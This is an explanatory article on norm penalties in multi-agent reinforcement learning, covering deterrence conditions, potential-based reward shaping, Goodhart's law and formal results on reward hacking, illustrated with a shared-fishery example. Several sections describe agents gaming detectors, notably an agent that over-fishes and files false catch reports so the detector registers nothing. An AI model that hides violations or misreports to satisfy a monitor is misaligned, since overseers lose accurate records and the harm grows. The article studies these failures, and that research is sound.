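# Norm penalties in multi-agent learning: when they stop violations and when agents game them

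## Shaped rewards, norm penalties and Goodhart's law

A norm penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an artificial agent's reward whenever a detector registers that the agent has broken a rule of its group. Norm penalties are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each, and shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward over time. The agent's policy is how it chooses an action in each situation, or state. Later rewards usually count for less, because the learner multiplies them by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

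When several agents learn in one environment, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. Researchers model this as a stochastic game (also called a Markov game), which has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule for how everyone's actions change the state, and a separate reward for each agent. An agent rarely has one policy that is best whatever the others do, so the usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies, one per agent, where no agent can do better by changing only its own. A game can have several Nash equilibria, and some may be much worse for everyone than others.

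### A lake with five fishers

A shared fishery shows why such a group might need a norm. The version in *Social Priors* (2026) comes from GovSim, a benchmark for sustained cooperation. Five agents share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and simultaneously, and the remaining fish then double, up to the lake's capacity of 100 tons. The game lasts 12 months.

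If each of the five agents takes 10 tons from a full lake, 50 tons remain and the lake refills. *Kant-Q* (2026) rebuilt the fishery for reinforcement learners and had them learn one common action for the whole group. They settled on 10 tons each when the lake was full, and each caught 120 tons over the year. Agents that learn separately have a reason to take more. For example, if the lake is full with two months left and the agents split whatever is there in the final month, all five can take 10 tons and then a fifth of the refilled lake, for a total of 30 tons each. An agent that takes 20 tons in the first of these months gains 10 tons then, but leaves the lake 20 tons short in the final month. Its own share of that loss is only 4 tons, so its net gain is 6 tons, whether the others take 10 or 20. The others lose 16 tons between them. If all five take 20 tons, they empty the lake a month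 early and each ends with 20 tons instead of 30.

That is a social dilemma, because each agent gains by a choice that leaves the group worse off. A natural norm limits each agent to its share of what the lake can replace, or 10 tons each when the lake is full.

### The penalty and the detector

Reward shaping means adding a designed term to an agent's reward to change how or what it learns. Its original purpose was speed. A football-playing agent that receives a reward only when someone scores learns slowly, and small rewards along the way help it. A norm penalty uses the same tool for another end:

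r' = r − λ·d

Here r is the reward from the environment (tons of fish), d equals 1 when the detector fires and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty in the same units as r. The agent learns from r'.

Let v equal 1 when the agent really breaks the norm and 0 otherwise. The formula does not include v. If d always equals v, any λ above 6 tons makes over-fishing a losing choice in the two-month example. But the detector can miss a violation (d = 0 when v = 1) or raise a false alarm (d = 1 when v = 0). If it misses some violations, λ must be larger, by the deterrence condition of the economics of punishment. The agent has no reason to treat a missed violation differently from good behaviour, since both bring the same r'.

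How far d strays from v depends a good deal on the norm. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that one simple rule can tell whether an agent has exceeded a harvest quota, while other regulations need a trained classifier. In a simulated lake, the program already records every catch. But *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) adapts its fishery norms from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's code of conduct, and these include reporting catches honestly and avoiding practices that endanger the fishery's long-term future. The simulation doesn't record whether a practice endangers the future, so somebody has to build a detector for it, and that detector will be an approximation. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, makes the same distinction between the true quality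 of a piece of research and the evaluator that scores it, and calls the evaluator the component "most exposed to gaming".

The penalty term can also apply to agents other than the violator. Sun and colleagues assume that no authority can fine anyone. They reduce each compliant agent's reward by a multiple of what the agents flagged as violators are seen to collect, so that compliant agents gain by boycotting them. The flagged agents then lose reward because of the boycott.

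### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Shaped rewards caused problems well before anyone used them for norms. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the way back.

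Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of shaping that rules this out. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s' the term

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

An agent earns a bonus for moving to a state of higher potential and loses it for moving back. In Klassen's example, every step has a reward of −1. If only steps in the right direction earn a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back together earn +1, and an agent that does not discount future rewards can go back and forth forever to collect more. If each state instead has a potential 3 higher than the one before, the agent loses 3 on the step back, and the round trip has a total reward of −2, the same as without shaping.

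In general, the discounted shaping terms along any path sum to −Φ(s₀), where Φ(s₀) is the potential of the starting state (terminal states get potential zero). The potential of every later state cancels because it is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, and discounting makes the two amounts equal. The agent's total reward is therefore its unshaped total minus a constant that doesn't depend on its policy, so the ranking of policies, including which is best, stays the same. Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any other added term can make an inferior policy look optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment in advance.

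Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to several agents. If the other agents' policies are fixed, the same cancellation applies to the remaining agent, so its best responses do not change. Since a Nash equilibrium consists of mutual best responses, the game's equilibria do not change either. But shaping changes which actions the agents explore, so when a game has several equilibria, it can change which one they reach.

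Their experiment shows how large that effect can be. One agent first chooses between a safe outcome worth 9 and a state in which two agents must pick matching actions: a match earns 10, a mismatch loses 10. Over 100 repetitions, unshaped learners reached the matching outcome 72% of the time. With a potential that favoured matching they reached it every time. With one that favoured mismatching they never did, and settled on the safe outcome, which is also an equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko then gave another set of agents plain bonuses that did not have the potential form, including 30 for entering the mismatch state. These agents converged on mismatching, which is no equilibrium of the original game at all. (The bonus of 30 more than covers the loss of 10.)

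Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) gave the converse for games in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, that an added term without the potential form may change the equilibria of some game.

In the two-month fishery, over-fishing is each agent's best choice, and the penalty is meant to change that. A potential-based term cannot do so, because it leaves the best choices unchanged. A norm penalty meant to change what is optimal therefore gives up the guarantee that potential-based terms carry, and no theorem of this kind then rules out the equivalent of riding in circles. The penalty may still work well in a given case, but the designer has to check whether it does.

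Over-fishing would remain the best choice even if a designer recast the norm penalty as a potential that changes during learning. *MARS-RA* (2026) cites later proofs that a designer can express arbitrary rewards this way and that the guarantee still holds when potentials change.

Potential-based shaping can still promote a norm without changing anyone's best responses if compliance is already an equilibrium, but not if violation pays whatever the others do, as in the lake example. Sun and colleagues describe two cars that meet on a road, each scoring 1 if both choose left or both choose right, and 0 otherwise. Both conventions are already equilibria, so a designer who wants everyone on the right could steer the learners there with potentials alone.

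### Goodhart's law

The gap between d and v is an example of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, in a discussion of British monetary policy, that a regularity in the data tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control. The popular version, quoted in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a proxy diverges from the goal it is meant to measure.

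In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting on the proxy also selects for the noise. Suppose the designer trains a hundred fishing policies, weighs their catches on an inaccurate scale and keeps the ten with the lowest readings. Some of those policies do fish lightly, but others were kept only because the scale read too low. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest variant to deal with, because a statistician can correct for the noise. However, *On Goodhart's law* shows that if extreme errors are common enough, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

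In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation leads into a region where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. The scale is accurate up to 25 tons but jams at zero above that, and the designer has tested it only on ordinary catches. One of the policies with the highest reward after penalties lands 60 tons in a month, which the scale records as zero.

In *causal* Goodhart, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. In past records, agents that report their catches early also fish less, because both habits come from policies that plan ahead. When the designer makes every agent report early, catches stay the same. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a parallel from language models, where a learned scorer may score longer answers higher if they happen to be more informative, and optimising against it then produces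 longer answers that are no better.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent manipulates the proxy to serve its own goal. For example, a fisher lands 20 tons but records 10 of them under the name of a neighbour that stayed ashore.

Manheim and Garrabrant place the cobra effect within the adversarial variant. The name comes from a story (they call it "supposed") in which the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In their model, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's metric. If the metric is −λ·d, this is the formula for the norm penalty, so a trained penalty always sets up the conditions for the cobra effect. Whether the effect follows depends on whether the agent can find an action that lowers d and leaves v unchanged. *Scaling Laws* left adversarial effects out of its results because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate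 the proxy strategically, and warned that later systems might not be. But a trial-and-error learner can exploit the proxy without a strategy, by stumbling on the neighbour's name once and finding that the extra catch goes unpunished.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category. The complaint seems fair for norm penalties, since most of what can go wrong with them would count as adversarial.

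### What a penalty can lead to

A finer set of terms describes what happens to the violation and to the harm behind it:

- Compliance: the agents stop breaking the norm, so v falls along with d. They take their 10 tons.
- Evasion: the violation continues, but the detector no longer registers it. The extra catch lands under the neighbour's name.
- Displacement: the penalised violation falls, while another act, agent, place or time takes over the harm. The agents respect the quota on the lake and empty the river that feeds it.
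- Reversal: the penalised behaviour becomes more frequent because of the penalty. An agent that needs a minimum income to stay in the game may fish more after a fine, to make up the loss.
- Abuse of enforcement: an agent uses a power to report or punish against others who comply, perhaps to have more of the lake to itself.

Compliance, evasion and displacement can all produce the same training log, with the detector firing less and less often. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs to measure v independently of the detector. Identifying displacement also requires a measure of the harm itself, such as the number of fish left in the whole catchment.

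The word "penalty" is also used for two different kinds of experiment. A trained penalty is part of the reward the agent learns from. Over many episodes, the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters to raise r', and the agent does not need a description of the rule. With a stated penalty, a language-model agent reads in its prompt that violations will be penalized, or loses points during a run, while its parameters stay fixed. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), for example, each model reads in its prompt that it is a villager who fishes from a shared lake and dies if its payoff becomes negative. Each model also chooses whether to give up some of its payoff to deduct a penalty from villagers who violate the community's standards.

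If such a villager fishes less after a deduction, that is evidence of how a model with its particular earlier training responds to this prompt. It is poor evidence of how the same model would behave after thousands of updates against the same detector, because those updates would favour any evasion the model could find. When trained agents learn to evade, that is good evidence of what a reward selects for in their environment, but much weaker evidence of how a model that has only read the rule would behave.

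Researchers disagree about how a designer should proceed. Some hold that agents weigh the gain from a violation against the expected penalty, so a penalty large enough for the chance of detection will stop it. Others expect optimisation to drive d to zero and leave v unchanged, because the detector is a hackable proxy, one that an agent can score well on while doing worse by the real goal. A third group would take the norm out of the reward and impose it as a constraint, a limit that agents must keep to however many fish they could catch by breaking it. Others would leave enforcement to the agents themselves, who share the lake and can report, punish or boycott one another.

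## The case that a large enough penalty stops violations

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than the punishment will cost them. Applied to norm penalties, his reasoning gives the size that λ must have. Suppose an agent gains g by breaking a norm, and the detector catches a violation with probability q. The agent ends up with g − λ if the detector fires and with g if it does not. On average that is

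q(g − λ) + (1 − q)g = g − qλ

Complying gains an agent nothing on this scale, so an agent benefits from violating only if g exceeds qλ. To deter the violation, λ must be larger than g/q.

In the two-month fishery, an agent gained 6 tons by over-fishing. To deter this, the penalty λ must be above 20 tons if the detector finds three violations in ten (q = 0.3), and above 60 tons if it finds only one in ten. Since the gain didn't depend on the other agents' catches, a penalty above the threshold removes the social dilemma.

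On this view, if an agent keeps breaking a norm, the designer has set the penalty λ too low for the chance of detection. Competition law uses the same logic. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) defines sanctions against cartels as penalties that make the expected payoff from collusion lower than the payoff from compliance.

There are good reasons to expect the condition to fit trained agents better than it fits people. People misjudge their chances or don't know the law, whereas a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts a policy towards higher average reward, which is the quantity in the condition. A court cannot collect more than an offender owns, but a designer can subtract any number from a reward. Raising λ is also free, while raising q may take better sensors or more inspectors. A designer with a poor detector can therefore,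 in principle, make up for it with a larger penalty. (This takes q as fixed. In the inspection game, where an inspector chooses how often to check, a larger penalty can lead to fewer checks instead of fewer violations.)

Large, rare penalties are hard to learn from, though. If each violation has a 10% chance of being penalized (q = 0.1), an agent has a 35% chance of avoiding a penalty on its first ten violations, and each unpenalized violation reinforces over-fishing.

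False alarms also increase the penalty needed to deter violations. If the detector fires on a compliant agent with probability f, that agent loses fλ on average, and violating is more profitable than complying whenever g exceeds (q − f)λ. With q = 0.3 and f = 0.1, the fishery needs a penalty above 30 tons instead of 20, and an agent that never over-fishes still loses at least 3 tons on average each time the detector checks it. If f equals q, no penalty deters violations, however large.

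### A bound for networks of agents

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) extends the idea to networked multi-agent systems (MAS), where a violation may result from several agents' actions and nobody sees everything that happened. The framework first has to determine whom to penalise. A shared ledger records every agent's actions. A supervising program tests whether earlier events help to predict later ones and, where they do, links them as cause and effect. A chain of k links from an agent's action to a harmful event has a weight of 0.8ᵏ, and the agent's responsibility ρ for the event is its share of the total weight. For example, if agent A's action is one link from the event and agent B's is three links away, the weights are 0.8 and 0.512, so A bears 61% of the responsibility and B 39%.

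The supervisor also tracks a statistic for each norm, such as the inequality of the agents' rewards. It adds up the amounts by which the statistic exceeds its normal level and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. For the next H steps, it subtracts λρ from the rewards of the agents with the most responsibility. An agent that keeps violating the norm receives a "policy patch", a small added network that blocks actions that would violate it.

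Alqithami's main theorem concerns an adversary that can gain at most g_max per step. If λH exceeds g_max, the long-run share of steps with a violation is supposed to be no higher than

η* = αH / (λH − g_max)

where α is the rate of false alarms that the designer tolerates. A designer could then pick any ceiling η* and calculate the penalty for it. Solving the formula for λ gives

λ = α/η* + g_max/H

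However, Alqithami states that the smallest sufficient penalty is (g_max + αH)/(Hη*), which is larger than the formula requires whenever η* is below 1. With g_max = 6, H = 25, α = 0.05 and a ceiling of η* = 10%, the formula requires 0.74, but the stated minimum is 2.9.

This slip alone would only make the designer overcautious, but the bound itself is also unsound. In the proof, the adversary can gain g_max at each of the H steps in a penalty window, or g_max·H in total, while the formula subtracts a single g_max. Using the total raises the required penalty to g_max + α/η*, which is 6.5 in the example. Under the stated minimum penalty of 2.9, an adversary that gained 6 per step would still have a net gain of 3.1 per step.

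The formula also has no term for missed violations, although Becker's condition depends on them. A detector that never fires has α = 0, so the formula gives a violation share of zero, even though no agent would ever be penalized. The theorem therefore cannot be right without a further assumption about how often the detector catches real violations.

Alqithami likens the penalty to potential-based shaping and argues that it makes undesirable equilibria suboptimal. A penalty that works like potential-based shaping cannot have this effect, because such shaping leaves a game's equilibria unchanged.

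The experiments are extensive, with 87,480 simulated runs over 324 combinations of settings. In one of the two games, agents request shares of a limited resource, and an allocation above a set size counts as a violation. The comparison is with agents that learn by PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, without the framework. The full framework lowered the violation rate in 96% of the combinations, by a median of 11.9%. Alqithami also ran parts of the framework separately in the resource game, and the violation rates show which part was responsible:

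| Agents | PPO alone | Penalties only | Patches only | Full framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.411 | 0.411 |
| 50 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.627 | 0.626 |
| 100 | 0.706 | 0.708 | 0.630 | 0.634 |

The penalties made no measurable difference. All of the improvement came from the patches, which block actions instead of penalizing them. This weakens Alqithami's conclusion that penalties proportional to responsibility are sufficient.

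Poor attribution doesn't seem to be the explanation. In runs where 10% of the agents misbehaved on purpose, the agent the framework ranked most responsible was one of them in 97% of the cases where it produced a score. Delay may have mattered more. The median time from the start of the misbehaviour to the first alarm was 71 steps, but Alqithami recommends a penalty window of 25 steps. To cancel what a violator gained before the alarm, the penalty per step would have to be almost three times the gain per step.

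A defender of penalties can reply that λ was too small. The resource game already subtracts an amount for every violation, 0.2 in the runs above, and the agents trained by PPO alone still broke the norm more than half the time. Across the study this amount ranged from 0.05 to 0.35, and Alqithami did not try values near 1. The reply may be correct, but the evidence for large penalties has to come from elsewhere.

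### Penalties set against a known gain

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, calculated a penalty that should be enough to stop violations, then tested it. In their public goods game, five agents each hold 1 unit and decide whether to put it into a common pot. The pot triples and all five share it equally. An agent that contributes gets back 0.6 of its own unit, so it gains 0.4 by keeping the unit.

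Each agent can fine another δ for keeping its unit, but loses c by doing so. If all four others fine a defector, it loses 4δ, so defecting leaves it worse off once δ is above 0.1. This is Becker's condition with g = 0.4, q = 1 and λ = 4δ.

The researchers trained agents with values of δ and c from 0 to 1.4, in steps of 0.1. From δ = 0.3 upwards, the agents always learned to cooperate fully, whatever c was. At δ = 0.2, they did so only if c was at most 0.4. The learners needed two to three times the calculated fine, depending on c. The calculation ignores c because an agent incurs c for punishing others whether or not it contributes. Tang and colleagues suggest that at δ = 0.2 the fine deters only weakly and a high c makes cooperation harder to learn. A designer who relies on the deterrence condition should therefore treat g/q as a minimum and set the fine higher.

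They also tested four grid games, again choosing fines to offset the gain from defecting. In the Coin Game, an agent earns 1 point for any coin, but its partner loses 2 if the coin is the partner's colour. With a fine of 1.1, just above the gain, the agents learned to leave each other's coins alone. In a foraging game with 12 agents, some can harvest forbidden berries worth 4 points instead of ordinary ones worth 3, but doing so permanently lowers the value of the ordinary berries to 1. A fine of 0.7 from each punisher stopped the forbidden harvesting. The method did better than every alternative the researchers tried, including standard learners that had punishment as an extra action.

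The method is "adaptive" because an agent punishes less often when its past fines have not reduced defection. This saves reward against opponents that never change, but it made almost no difference when all the agents were learning. In the Coin Game, the group earned 24.63 with the feature and 24.62 without it. Among learners, nearly all of the benefit came from a fixed fine larger than the gain from defecting.

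Pricing algorithms offer a case closer to real regulation. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2024) simulates two platforms that each set one price for buyers and another for sellers. Both platforms use Q-learning, which estimates the long-run profit from each possible pair of prices, given the prices in the last period, and updates the estimate after every new result. The platforms never communicate, but they learn to collude tacitly, keeping profits above the competitive level even when they give little weight to the future. This may also happen in real markets. The paper cites an estimate that pricing algorithms raised margins in German petrol retailing by about 15%.

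Idowu and colleagues' survey describes a proposal to counter collusion by adding a penalty to the learning rule. The penalty applies when a platform's price exceeds market averages. As the deterrence view predicts, the level of collusion falls sharply as the penalty grows, approaching zero when it is large. Zero on the usual scale means that profits are no higher than under competition.

In both of these studies, the rule stayed the same while the agents learned. *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, by Cheang, José and Sichman, adds a regulator, a learning agent that can rewrite the norm. Five players draw on a shared resource that grows fastest at half its capacity of 50,000 units. At that level it regrows by 3,750 units a round, or 750 per player, while each player can take up to 1,500. The regulator sets a consumption limit and a multiplier that determines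 the fine for exceeding it. Its reward depends on the players' total consumption, so it does badly if they exhaust the resource.

In one experiment, the researchers fixed the multiplier at 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 and let the regulator choose only the limit. They did ten runs for each value. Total consumption settled at a higher level with multipliers of 2 and 3 than with 0.5 and 1, which suggests that the players had kept more of the resource alive. Letting the regulator choose the multiplier as well brought no noticeable gain.

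The other experiment varied how often the regulator could act. Systems in which it acted every 50 or 100 player steps did better than those with gaps of 200 or 500. With a gap of 500, it makes only two decisions in a 1,000-step episode, which may be too few to prevent a collapse. But in the 50-step version, consumption reached about 600,000 units per episode and then dropped by a third, which the researchers attributed to unstable training.

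These results are weaker evidence for deterrence than they first seem. Cheang and colleagues measured consumption, not violations. The regulator could also move the limit, so good results might come as much from better limits as from agents obeying them. Cheang and colleagues also say they don't know whether the pattern continues beyond a multiplier of 3.

### Agents that avoid the penalty and fail the task

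The deterrence condition compares violating a norm with complying, but an agent can usually also give up on the task that tempts it to violate. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this third option matters. It simulates a community in which a newcomer has to complete a task, such as ordering at a café counter and then leaving, without breaking a hidden norm. It uses 50 made-up, arbitrary norms, such as which door to use or how a queue should bend, so that no agent could know them in advance. The newcomer's reward is its task reward minus λ for each violation, and the detector is exact.

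The researchers used a version of Q-learning to train a separate neural network for each norm for a million steps. They designed the test episodes so that the shortest route always broke the norm. When they removed the penalties for violations and collisions, the networks completed every task. With the penalties, the networks completed the task in 10.7% of episodes, and in only 8.0% did they complete it without a violation. A planning program that knew the norms completed every task without violations, so the norms had not made the tasks impossible.

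The networks probably learned to avoid penalties before they had found a permitted route to the reward. An agent can avoid most penalties by standing still. But the comparison removes the penalties for violations and collisions together, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from the norm penalty. The networks achieved full success in a third of the episodes with norms about which places an agent may enter, but in none of the episodes with norms about timing, queues or shared resources. A second network design had the same weakness but did slightly better overall, at 12.7%.

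If this explanation is correct, a larger λ would probably make matters worse. Idowu and colleagues warn of a similar effect in markets, where harsh sanctions against collusion could also discourage useful cooperation.

Li and colleagues also tested language-model agents. These agents saw a red mark appear on anyone who broke the norm, but nobody trained them on it, so the results concern stated penalties. The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed the task without a violation in 55.3% of episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0%, and in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm. Many of its violations therefore came from not knowing the norm, and a heavier penalty does not supply that information.

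Punishing one offender is also supposed to deter others who see it. The language models learned most about the norm from their own violations, less from seeing others sanctioned, and almost nothing from others' compliance. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It kept this belief while other agents made 173 unsanctioned moves that contradicted it, and gave it up only after it was sanctioned itself.

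### How closely the detectors tracked the violation

In the experiments where penalties worked, violations were unusually easy to detect. The regulator based its fines on how much each player consumed, which the simulation records exactly, so q = 1 and f = 0.

Tang and colleagues used a learned detector instead. Each agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would reduce its own reward the most, and treats an action as defection if the network assigns it more than an even share of the probability. This detects harm to the punisher, and in these games defection consists of harming others. They then froze the detector while the agents learned to avoid its fines. An agent could have exploited any mistake in the detector, but the games offered few ways to disguise a defection because, for example, it is always clear whether a coin belongs to the partner.

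They also showed how much the detector matters by replacing the trained network with a random one and keeping the same fines. The group's reward fell from 24.6 to 0.01 in the Coin Game and from 439 to 61 in the foraging game. A random detector fires as often on good behaviour as on bad, so q equals f and the fines cannot deter. A rival method in their comparison, which gave agents a bonus for punishing, failed in a related way. In the Coin Game, both agents ended up punishing every action, so neither learned to collect coins.

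The pricing penalty detects violations least reliably of the three, because a price above the average is only a sign of collusion. If the penalty uses the average of the two platforms' current prices, platforms that charge the same high price never exceed it and can collude without being penalized. If it uses an average of past prices, it would apply while they raised their prices, but not once the high price had become the norm. Chica and colleagues also note that their model allows the collusive price to be lower than the competitive one in some markets. There, the penalty would push prices in the direction that the colluding platforms prefer. The reported fall in collusion suggests that neither problem arose in the simulated markets, where costs and demand stayed constant and the platforms could choose from only a limited set of prices.

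q is harder to secure outside a simulation. Idowu and colleagues point out that investigators can trace a human cartel to particular decisions, but may be unable to tell which agent, or which part of its training, produced a collusive outcome. A developer can also make a small change to a sanctioned agent and redeploy it as a new one with a clean record. The effects of a penalty used in training would persist because they are in the agent's parameters, but a fine or ban tied to the agent's identity would no longer apply.

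In Becker's condition, q is a property of the detector that the offender can't change. That assumption was reasonable for these experiments because no agent could alter a record, hide a catch or choose what the detector saw.

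## The case that agents learn to satisfy the detector instead of the norm

Suppose a fishing agent can influence what the detector sees. It can keep its quota, over-fish openly, or over-fish and file a false report. The false report costs it 1 ton, say in time spent hiding the catch, and the detector registers nothing. The managers of the fishery then misjudge how many fish are left, so this option does slightly more harm than open over-fishing. With a penalty of λ = 10, the options compare as follows (harm is on the same scale as tons of fish):

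| Option | Payoff | Harm | Detected | Payoff after penalty | Payoff minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the quota | 10 | 0 | – | 10 | 10 |
| Over-fish openly | 16 | 8 | yes | 6 | 8 |
| Over-fish and misreport | 15 | 9 | no | 15 | 6 |

Without the penalty, the agent over-fishes openly because that has the highest payoff, 16. The penalty leads it to misreport, which reduces recorded violations to zero but raises harm from 8 to 9.

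A larger penalty would not help, because the agent gives up open over-fishing as soon as λ exceeds 1 ton, the amount it loses by filing a false report, and from then on it never incurs the penalty. Becker's condition then applies to the false reports. No penalty is large enough if the detector exposes none of them. Misreporting gains the agent 5 tons over compliance, so if the detector exposed one false report in ten, λ would have to be above 50 tons.

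On the Goodhart view, an agent that optimises against an imperfect detector usually learns to satisfy the detector instead of the norm, because the most profitable violations are often the ones the detector misses. Several theoretical results support this view, though most prove less than their papers' titles suggest.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy reward and a true reward are *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

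In the fishing example, let the true reward be the payoff minus the harm, and let the proxy be the payoff after the penalty. Switching from keeping the quota to misreporting raises the proxy from 10 to 15 and lowers the true reward from 10 to 6, so the pair is hackable. It was hackable before the penalty too, because the plain payoff is higher for both kinds of over-fishing than for compliance. The penalty correctly moves open over-fishing below compliance in the proxy's ranking, but it also moves it below misreporting, which has a lower true reward.

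A proxy can omit some of what the owner values and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot earns reward only for the attic and the bedroom, it never prefers a worse result to a better one. If it earns reward only for the attic, it prefers a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth twice as much.

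But this works only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Skalse and colleagues' main theorem covers sets of policies that allow small changes in every direction, such as the set of all stochastic policies. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value and so gives no guidance.

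A policy's expected reward is a sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state (with later steps discounted), weighted by the reward for that action. The proxy and the true reward are both weighted sums of the same frequencies. Unless both increase in exactly the same direction, some small change in the frequencies raises one and lowers the other.

Even a perfect detector can fail this demanding standard. Suppose the designer improves the detector so that it also catches misreporting. Keeping the quota, over-fishing openly and misreporting now have proxy rewards (payoffs after the penalty) of 10, 6 and 5, and true rewards of 10, 8 and 6. Both rewards rank the three choices the same way, so they agree when comparing agents that each stick to one choice. But an agent that keeps its quota 40% of the time and misreports 60% of the time has a higher proxy reward than one that always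 over-fishes openly (7 against 6) and a lower true reward (7.6 against 8). The pair of rewards is hackable because the penalty is the same for both violations, although their harms differ.

Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't help. Skalse and colleagues showed that the theorem also covers the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best one.

For a finite list of policies, they proved that there is always an informative unhackable proxy that does not copy the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later found that this also requires that the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on one line. It also derived the main theorem from a more general one that covers agents with a wrong model of their environment. Neither result shows how to build a safe detector. The proof for finite lists starts from the true reward and alters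 it until two policies tie, but a designer who could write down the true reward would not need a proxy.

### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Hackability concerns pairs of policies, regardless of the order in which a learner reaches them. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why training on a proxy often helps at first and does harm later.

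Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its action frequencies. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never randomise. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction.

Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If this is less than 90° from the direction of the true reward, both rewards rise. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and can go no further that way. It then moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

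The fishing example shows this effect if the harms are changed to 16 units for open over-fishing and 7 for misreporting. The payoffs after the penalty stay at 10 for compliance, 6 for open over-fishing and 15 for misreporting, while the true rewards become 10, 0 and 8. An agent that starts by picking each option a third of the time has a true reward of 6, and it raises the proxy fastest mainly by replacing open over-fishing with misreporting. When open over-fishing has disappeared, the agent misreports 69% of the time and the true reward has risen to 8.6. After that, the proxy can rise only if misreporting also replaces compliance, which lowers the true reward to 8. With the original harms, the angle is more than 90° and the true reward falls from the start.

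Karwowski and colleagues measured how common the pattern is in small simulated environments such as grids and trees. They generated pairs of random reward functions, built proxies by mixing the two, and computed policies at increasing levels of optimisation. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. This suggests that the fall is common but not universal, though the figure can't be taken as an estimate for norm penalties, because the proxies were random mixtures of rewards and weren't designed to detect anything.

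The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training. The designer must supply the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain, relative to how far the policy has moved, drops below a limit that depends on this angle. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of that reward on average, depending on the environment. For a norm penalty, the angle depends on which violations the detector misses, so a designer who doesn't know which ones it misses has little basis for choosing the angle.

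In Karwowski and colleagues' account, each new face can change the direction of training, so the true reward could rise and fall several times. The later paper *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies methods that apply a proxy when a language model produces its answers, without retraining the model. Under the paper's conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as the proxy's influence grows.

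The severity of the outcome depends on how common extreme errors in the measure are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* separates a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. It assumes that the errors are independent of the goal, which is a poor assumption for a detector that agents try to avoid, since they have most reason to hide their most profitable violations. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They found that dependence does not change the type of effect if extreme values of both the goal and the errors are rare. Where extreme errors are common, they constructed a case in which over-optimisation occurs.

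In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) considered the 2022 definition of hackability too restrictive and proposed another. Their definition starts from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving before anyone optimises the proxy. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if optimising it leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves.

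Suppose the base policy in the original fishing example is to keep to the quota half the time, over-fish openly half the time, and never misreport. Under this policy, the payoff after the penalty correlates perfectly with the true reward, which averages 9, so a designer who tested the detector on records from the policy would find nothing wrong with it. But optimising that payoff leads to misreporting and a true reward of 6.

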